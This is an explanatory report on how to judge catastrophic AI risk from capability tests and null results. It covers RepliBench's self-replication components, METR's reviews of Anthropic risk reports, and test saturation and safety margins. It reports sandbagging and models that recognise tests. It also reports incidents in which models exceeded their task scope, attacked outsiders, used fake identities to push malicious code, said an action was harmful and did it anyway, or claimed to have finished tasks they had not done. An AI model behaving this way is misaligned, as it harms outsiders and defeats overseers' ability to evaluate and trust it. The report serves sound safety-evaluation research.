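Trials with human participants take months, so developers and governments rely mostly on tests they can run on a model alone. If a test finds no sign of a capability (a null result), either the model lacks the capability or the test missed it. A null result should therefore make an assessor less confident that the model has the capability, by an amount that depends on how often the test misses a capability that is present.

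### How far a null result moves the estimate

If 1,000 models each have a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, about 200 will have it. A test that reveals the capability in 70% of the models that have it will find 140 and miss 60. If the test never flags a model that lacks the capability, the other 800 also produce null results. Of the 860 models with null results, 60 have the capability, or 7%. A test that reveals it 95% of the time misses 10, so 10 of the 810 models with null results have the capability, or 1.2%.

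In general, if *p* is the credence before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the credence after a null result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The probability assigned before the test matters as much as the test itself. If the next generation of models has a 60% chance of having the capability, a null result on the same test, which has a 70% chance of detecting the capability when it is present, lowers that to 31%. A developer that repeats last year's test on a much stronger model and gets the same null result therefore has less reason to be reassured than it had last year.

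In the running example (2% a year with the capability, 0.2% without it), a 20% credence that the capability is present gives a risk of 0.56% for the coming year. A null result lowers this to 0.33% if the test detects the capability 70% of the time, and to 0.22% if it detects it 95% of the time. The risk can't fall below the 0.2% that exists without AI. For autonomous replication, this minimum is close to zero, so the risk falls in proportion to the credence, and a better test is worth more.

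### Where the detection rate comes from

To measure a detection rate directly, testers would need many models known to have the capability. They have none when the capability is undemonstrated, so the 70% or 95% is a judgement about how well the testing elicits what a model can do.

Tests of ordinary skills show how much elicitation matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested more than 30 leading systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models using a basic scaffold with models using the best scaffolds that outside developers had built. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The better scaffolds made the largest difference in late 2024, when they raised average success on a set of software tasks by almost 40%. Even the newest model with a basic scaffold did not match the best pairing of model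 and scaffold from the previous generation. A tester with basic tools may therefore see performance a generation behind what a skilled user can get. AISI acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do.

Repeating a test helps only if the second attempt could succeed where the first failed. If a test detects a capability in 70% of the models that have it, one null result lowers a 20% credence that a model has the capability to 7%, and a second, independent null result lowers it to 2.2%. But if the test misses the other 30% because the testers lack some tool, a second run without that tool will miss the same models, and the credence stays at 7%. Ten null results from one team using one set of methods may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

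A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when instructed to, but at the time of its report it had seen no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. Even a small chance of sandbagging changes what a null result means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of capable models would sandbag, and that a test detects the capability in only 10% of those but in 95% of the others. The test then detects the capability in 86.5% of capable models overall, and a null result lowers a 20% credence that a model has it to 3.3%. But two-thirds of the capable models the test misses are sandbagging, and these are the most worrying cases.

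### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench* tests the parts of autonomous replication separately. It adapts fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back to the combination of events that could cause it. AISI starts from a model that has copied itself across the internet and works back to four abilities it would need. The model must obtain its own weights (the numbers that define it), get copies running on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access while avoiding human control. AISI tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks in a closed environment, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

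AISI argues that a model that can't perform all the tasks probably can't replicate itself. It does not claim that a model that passes them all can replicate itself, because the model may manage each task separately but fail to combine them in the real world. The test is therefore much better for ruling out replication than for confirming it.

The argument from failure depends on each ability being necessary. In AISI's first tests, every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use. The institute inferred that models would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without human help. A model with a human accomplice wouldn't have that problem, and the same models handled cryptocurrency payments well. Failure to run a copy of itself on another computer is stronger evidence, because a model can't replicate without doing this, even if it has help with money.

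AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A model needed only one success in ten attempts to get credit for a task. A model with a 7% chance of succeeding on each attempt would score about 52%, so the scores make models look more reliable than they are. But a failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it had ten chances to show it.

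Some of the failures may have had causes other than a lack of ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, skip parts that seemed unethical, or identify the environment as simulated and refuse to continue. Others stopped early despite instructions not to. A refusal may be a good sign about the model's propensity, but it is almost no evidence about its capability. Testers who count refusals as failures will overestimate their detection rate.

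### From 5% to 60%

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the success rate on AISI's self-replication tests at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings, so the 2025 result does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of replicating. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

An average over component tasks can hide the component that matters most. Suppose a model's success rates on the four abilities are 95%, 90%, 45% and 10%. The average is 60%, but if replication requires all four and success on each is independent, the model replicates only 3.8% of the time. If the weakest ability improves from 10% to 90%, the average rises to 80% and the chance of replication rises ninefold, to about 35%.

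AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to run copies of themselves and maintain access to the computers. An assessor at that time had reason to think replication was unlikely, but also that progress on the two weaker abilities could change this quickly.

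Those results are more than a year old, and a null result applies only to the models and tools tested. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since its first tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Developers combine many null results into an overall judgement, and outsiders can check whether the evidence supports it. Anthropic has published outside reviews since a trial run in October 2025. In that trial's report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed that report and several later ones.

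The February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included an internal survey on how people used the model. In its review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

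On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The lack of reports is also a null result, with a fairly high detection rate if many people have tried the model on their own work. A lack of reports is less informative about a model that only its developer can use.

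*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither.

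A low rating based on a model's lack of a capability may not hold for the next model, which may have it. Strong safeguards might still work on a more capable system. Developers who rely on a missing capability need to repeat their tests often and have other protections ready before a test finds it.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters because a rating of "low" is informative only if the assessor would have rated a high risk differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a company would publish "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. Reading "low" should then reduce the probability of high risk only from 10% to 6.6%.

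On November 5, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its second review of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for this review, but readers saw much less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors move faster. METR also thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore learn what METR concluded, but they can't repeat its reasoning or judge how much a different interpretation of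 the evidence would change the conclusion.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, and that the company is now less confident in its "low" rating for that hazard.

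When a test becomes saturated, meaning that nearly all models pass it, a developer loses the null results it had relied on, but the passes don't show that the models are dangerous. Suppose every model with a dangerous capability passes a certain test, and only 5% of models without it do. If a developer initially puts the probability that a model has the capability at 20%, a pass raises it to 83% and a failure lowers it to zero. A few years later, models have improved in general, and 90% of those without the capability also pass. A pass now raises the probability only from 20% to 22%. A failure would still rule the capability out, but hardly any model fails.

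The developer can write a harder test, but this takes time, and the new test may soon saturate too. The developer can also run slower studies of what people achieve with the model, or assume that the capability is present. RepliBench will face the same problem if models pass all its tasks. AISI's argument that models probably can't replicate would no longer apply, but the results wouldn't show that they can.

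### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may refuse a task it would otherwise attempt, as some did in RepliBench, which makes a capability harder to detect. It may also behave better than it would if it thought the consequences were real, which makes a propensity harder to detect. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

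Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which AISI deliberately left internet access on. The model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Improved training should also lead to better behaviour in ordinary use, whereas awareness of the test would make the newer models' clean results much weaker evidence.

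Good scores on tests of behaviour aren't enough to settle whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game such tests, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine control.

### Safety margins

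A developer can allow for missed capabilities by acting when a model's test results reach a warning level set below the dangerous level. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin. It has to cover any ability the test fails to bring out and any progress models may make before the next test.

AISI's figures give a rough idea of how large the margin should be. It estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months, if not faster. Over six months, the longest interval that Anthropic's policy allows between risk assessments, that length would grow by a factor of about 1.7. If better elicitation could also double it, the margin would need to be a factor of about 3.4. For a hazard that becomes serious once models can complete eight-hour tasks, the developer should then act when its tests show models completing 2.4-hour tasks. If safeguards take another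 eight months to build, it should start building them when tests show 1.2-hour tasks.

Such factors are hard to justify precisely, which is why Anthropic dropped its six-fold buffer. But having no margin amounts to assuming that elicitation is perfect and that progress stops between tests. METR's November finding is an example of a margin working more or less as intended, since a model can plausibly cross an early warning threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low. The drawback is that some warnings will come long before any danger, and developers will be tempted to dismiss them.

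If models are increasingly able to recognise tests, a developer should assume a larger elicitation gap and lower the warning level. With a fourfold gap instead of a twofold one, the warning in the example comes at 1.2 hours instead of 2.4. Saturation also limits how high the warning level can be set. If the longest task in the test takes two hours, the developer can't distinguish a model that could manage 2.4 hours from one that could manage twenty. The developer should either set the warning level below two hours or treat any model that completes every task as having crossed the warning level.

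A margin works only if the test understates ability by a limited amount. A model that fails on purpose could score far below any warning level, however low. The developer would then need evidence that is hard for the model to control, such as how it performs after further training on the task, or whether it fails at things that much weaker models do well.

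## How likely harm is once the capability exists

Even a perfect test would show only what a model can do, so rating the hazard also requires P(H | C), the chance of harm once the capability exists. This might seem the easier of the two factors to estimate, because for weapons it depends largely on people, whose past behaviour is on record. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets out GovAI's model of one such hazard, an epidemic deliberately caused by a lone attacker. Lone attackers include groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths.

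### Six quantities

Righetti multiplies six quantities, which describe whole populations, not particular suspects:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, given how long they would keep trying
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, including the police
- the rate at which such people set out to do it in a given year
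- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into expected deaths. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. The table shows the central estimates for each group without help from advanced AI, and the last column is their product.

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Practical success | Attempts a year per million people | Yearly chance of a release |
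|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 0.3 | 0.59% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.16% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.03% |

Together, the three groups have just under a 0.8% chance of causing a release each year. Righetti estimates that a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.15%.

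In the model's next scenario, AI systems cross two capability thresholds. They cross the first if, in a controlled trial, their help enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and the second if expert judges find AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly probability rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Over five years, the central estimates are about 0.7% and 5%, which would move the hazard from "remote" to "unlikely" on the matrix at the start of this report.

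Most of the increase comes from the less expert groups. Laboratory success among graduates rises from 1% to 11%, and the PhDs' share of the risk falls from about three-quarters to a fifth. Righetti also doubles the rate of attempts among graduates and everyone else, which is consistent with several experts' comments in interviews that people are more likely to try something they expect to work. Without the doubling, the new central estimates multiply to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on how a new capability would affect people's motives, which laboratory trials can't measure.

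### Heists, diets and a survey

Righetti had little direct evidence for several of these quantities, so combined case studies, reference classes and the first of the two Forecasting Research Institute surveys described earlier. Based on past plots, Righetti estimates that about a third of attackers willing to spend a month on an attack would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Righetti roughly checked these figures against studies of how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

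Perseverance matters because the survey's respondents expected most graduates who succeed without AI to need at least a year. Few attackers would keep going that long, so to raise the overall success rate much, an AI system would have to help people who would otherwise give up within a few months.

Rates of practical success varied widely between the reference classes. A database of attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons records 263 successes in 581 attempts (45%), but the rate was only 21% for individuals who sought biological agents. In a study of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded (78%). Of 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War, two injured their target (6%). Righetti used the heist rate as an upper limit and the assassination rate as a lower one, and chose estimates between them. Righetti raised the estimates for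 people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, since they are probably more capable than most.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year without the AI capabilities (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with them (0.1% to 3.3%). The reviewers may have anchored on the report's figures, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

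With AI, Righetti's central estimate rises about sevenfold and the reviewers' sixfold. These ratios are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves, because an error in the base rate of attempts affects the estimates with and without AI alike and largely cancels out. An assessor could reasonably conclude that the capability would multiply the risk several times and still not know which row of the matrix the hazard belongs in.

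### What makes the range so wide

The estimate for a world with the two capabilities runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, a factor of 85. The inputs contribute to this width very unequally. These are Righetti's 90% ranges for the PhD group without AI help:

| Input | 90% range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 |
| Laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 10 |
| Practical success | 40% to 100% | 2.5 |
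| Attempts a year per million people | 0.03 to 3 | 100 |
| Chance of becoming an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 |

Multiplying the five ratios would give a factor of 100,000, but that would require every input to be at its extreme at once. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the ratios *r* combine as follows:

combined ratio = 10^√((log₁₀ *r*₁)² + (log₁₀ *r*₂)² + …)

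For this group, the range spans a factor of about 360. Knowing the exact rate of laboratory success would reduce that only to about 220, while knowing the exact rate of attempts would reduce it to about 39. Righetti's range for all three groups together is narrower, spanning a factor of 70, partly because errors in the three estimates can offset one another.

Laboratory success matters more for science graduates, where the range is 0.1% to 4%. Trials can narrow that range, as Active Site's trial with beginners has begun to do. The rate of attempts is much harder to study. Records of past plots suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. Righetti also compared epidemic terrorism with attempts to assassinate US presidents, which gave a rate of about 0.1. A calculation from the number of people who hold certain extreme beliefs gave between 0.00002 and 0.01, and some survey respondents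 went as high as 100. Righetti thought some of the survey answers were unreasonably high and gave the past cases more weight.

The record of past cases is also incomplete. Police may not publicise a plot they have foiled, and nobody may ever learn of one that the attacker abandoned. For one poison, the public record contains about eight US incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year actually had such intentions. Rates of violence also rise and fall. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so even a complete record might be a poor guide to the next decade. Governments with secret intelligence may be able to produce a better estimate than outside researchers.

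The likelihood of harm once a capability exists is often more uncertain than the likelihood that the capability will emerge, at least for capabilities that developers may soon reach. If an assessor estimates at least a 5% chance that a capability will arrive within the period, that estimate can be too low by at most a factor of 20, since no probability exceeds 100%.

### Attackers who respond to defences

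Some specialists in terrorism risk object to giving attacks a fixed probability, as an engineer might for equipment failures, because attackers can learn which targets and methods the authorities are guarding against and choose others. In 2008 the US National Academies criticised the Department of Homeland Security's model of bioterrorism for treating attackers' decisions as chance events. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes a similar argument. An assessor who uses fixed attack probabilities to decide what to defend may recommend the wrong defences, because attackers will respond to them.

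Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of would-be attackers seek help from developer A's model and 20% from developer B's, and that 5% succeed with either model. Developer A then adds safeguards that cut the success rate on its model to 0.5%. If the attackers' choices stay fixed, the overall success rate falls to 1.4%. If they all move to developer B, the overall rate stays at 5%, and an assessor who assumed fixed shares would credit developer A with a large reduction in risk that did not occur.

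Righetti acknowledges that experts have long disputed the use of such methods for terrorism. Righetti replies that modellers can improve them by keeping the model simple and open to inspection, discussing the threat in words as well as numbers, and drawing on a range of expert opinion. These are good practices, but they don't stop attackers from adapting.

A better defence of the model is that it describes a population. Insurers can estimate the number of burglaries in a city without predicting which houses burglars will choose, as long as conditions stay much the same. Righetti's figures assume no further safeguards, and under that assumption the rate could be stable even if every attacker chooses freely. Lone attackers may also adapt less than organised groups do. Righetti cites research that found many lone attackers incompetent and prone to practical mistakes.

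The objection is much more serious when an assessor uses the model to predict what a particular safeguard will achieve, since a new safeguard gives attackers a reason to change their plans. It also applies when the capability arrives, which may attract people who would otherwise have chosen another weapon or none. Righetti roughly allows for this by doubling the rate of attempts, which makes the second factor depend partly on the first.

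### What developers have caught

AI companies can see some attempts at misuse directly, which might offer better data on intentions than presidential assassination plots do. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's September misuse report, its third since March 2025. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found misuse by spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored propaganda groups, among others. It also blocked research that could have contributed to biological weapons.

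One of the biological cases was a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. The request may therefore have come from a terrorist, a careless scientist or a careful one, and an assessor counting attempts at misuse has to decide which.

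Anthropic also stated that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found, so they can't show how common misuse is. A complete list of detected attempts would still be a poor basis for a rate, because better monitoring would raise the count even if nobody's behaviour changed. Monitoring also has gaps, such as the one in Anthropic's coverage of its contractors' chats, and no developer can watch what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

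The number of detected attempts is also a poor basis for estimating how often attempts succeed. Suppose a developer detects and blocks 20 attempts in a year, and no attack takes place. If its monitoring catches half of all attempts, another 20 went unblocked and failed. If it catches 2%, another 980 did. The developer can't tell which is true from the 20 attempts it detected, but the estimated success rate depends on it. By the same reasoning as for the part that survives *n* trials, 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14% per attempt, while 980 failures rule out a rate much above 0.3%.

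An assessor could have learned little about the undemonstrated capability even from a full count of cases. Only one case in Anthropic's report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its newer and more powerful Fable or Mythos models. The company judged that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has restricted their use for a wide range of biological questions.

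### Replication needs no misuser

Autonomous replication can happen without anyone wanting it to, so the assessor doesn't have to estimate how many people have bad intentions. Once a model is capable of replicating, the likelihood of harm depends on its propensity to do so and on how often it runs with enough access to act. A popular model runs millions of times a day, far more often than a lone attacker could make attempts, so even a tiny propensity matters.

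A July 2026 security incident during AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 with open internet access gives some idea of how propensity and opportunity combine, although it involved attacks on outsiders, not replication. AISI's *Incident Report* covers all seven models that attempted the challenge, which was set on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

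Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3% of its 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These percentages are less precise than they would be if the runs were independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had also created an unusual opportunity by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and not telling the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules, but some models broke rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge.

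The measured rate of harmful behaviour depends heavily on how often models have the opportunity for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in tests that a faulty set-up had connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. But it found three of the four among roughly 141,000 records in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. In AISI's test, where Mythos 5 had open access and a very hard task, the rate was about one in five. An assessor who used the lowest of these rates would mostly be measuring how rarely models had the chance to misbehave.

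### Measuring propensity

Researchers can compare models more fairly by giving them all the same opportunities. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges for AISI. Each specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. A separate AI system simulated the surroundings, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read the models' written reasoning to find out why some had held back.

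| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
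| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models that never attacked may present different risks. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might have attacked if it had been more capable or the task had been easier. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would have been harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

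GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for another reason. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models. In 89% of its runs, however, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. The model might behave differently on the real internet, although its attacks exceeded the limits of its task either way.

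Järviniemi and colleagues found that asking a model what it thinks of an action, though easier than other ways of measuring propensity, can be badly misleading. They recreated the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When it resumed the task, it attacked anyway in every run the researchers observed. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

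Propensity also varies with the situation a model is in. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 models in 11 test environments and varied 12 features of those environments, six strategic and six not. The two kinds of feature explained about equal amounts of the unsanctioned behaviour, and strategic features were neither more nor less influential in more capable models. The paper found some evidence that models are becoming more sensitive to conflicts between goals. A figure for a model's propensity therefore needs a description of the conditions under which it was measured.

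A model's propensity to replicate itself is easier to study than attackers' intentions, because researchers can run the same model hundreds of times in a simulation, even before it is able to replicate in reality. But the AISI results cover only cyber tasks, and a model that attacks outsiders to finish a task might have no tendency to copy itself.

The assessor also needs to know the propensity of the first model able to replicate, and that model may not exist yet. Mythos 5 attacked 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1, a later version of the same model, so a measurement on one model may be a poor guide to its successor. A developer has far more control over opportunity than over propensity. Since the July incident, AISI has stopped allowing models internet access by default and has required its testers to justify it.

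## Historical judgments: igniting the atmosphere and particle colliders

In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether it might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. In 1999, others asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the planet. Nobody had seen either disaster happen, and a direct experiment to rule one out would have risked causing it. Like today's assessors of AI, these physicists had to rely on argument, and critics have since examined their reasoning closely.

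### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Edward Teller asked at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, California, in July 1942 whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction spread around the world. Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski were also at the meeting, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023).

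J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that the two men concluded they needed more experiments to be sure. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled calculating at the time that ignition was "incredibly unlikely".

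Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. He wrote the surviving report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), with Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, though popular accounts often place it before the first bomb test, in July 1945. The physicists probably used similar reasoning before the test, but the report doesn't make clear how complete it was by then. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions at the time of the test had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

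### The energy balance

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons. The electrons emit X-rays, which carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the rates of energy gain and loss at different temperatures, and called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. If it is above one, the reaction dies out.

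Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every fusion released the maximum usable energy and, in one version of the calculation, that nuclei fused whenever they collided. The calculated energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. An earlier calculation had found that the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60, even at 100 times the temperature needed to ignite the fuel proposed for a hydrogen bomb.

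The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, which was the one feature that troubled them. But only bombs much larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures. In that much air, the electrons would also have lost energy by passing it to light, which would have helped to stop the reaction.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but their closing lines were more cautious. They mentioned a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

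That work supported their conclusion. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily such nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability was lower than the one assumed in 1946. In 1979 the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They also calculated that an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as Earth's oceans could burn if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off. The largest bomb ever exploded released about 50 megatons.

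### Compton's "three in one million"

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth at "more than approximately three in one million", but the calculated figure was "slightly less", so the work continued. Later accounts have changed the number. Horgan, for example, gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

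In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a reason for alarm. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. In 2000 Bethe gave the physicist Adrian Kent a different explanation through an intermediary, suggesting that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) thinks Compton probably did say something of the kind, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article.

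Kent could find no calculation that would produce the figure, whoever was responsible for it. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, and a ratio of 60 can't be converted into a chance of three in a million. The chance is zero if the physics is right, so it depends on how likely the physics is to be wrong, which the calculation doesn't measure. Compton might still have believed the chance was about that size. Bethe recalled that Compton had not seen the detailed calculations and remained worried.

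Later measurements and calculations are much better evidence for Bethe's view than the atmosphere's survival, which doesn't settle whether he or Compton was right. A risk of three in a million would almost always have left the atmosphere intact too.

### The Moon as a safety record

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes the fear that a collision might create a strangelet, a tiny particle of hypothetical "strange matter" that would absorb all the ordinary matter it touched. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the alarm seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned strangelets while trying to calm a different fear, that RHIC would create black holes. He called a strangelet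 disaster "not plausible", but the media took up the question.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain that strange matter could cause a disaster only if four conditions held. It would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. The collider would have to be able to produce such lumps, and they would have to be negatively charged, because positively charged lumps would repel other nuclei. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely.

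They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years, and some of the collisions resemble RHIC's. If *N* such collisions have not destroyed the Moon, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/*N*. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so its total risk should be below roughly 2 × 10¹¹ divided by *N*.

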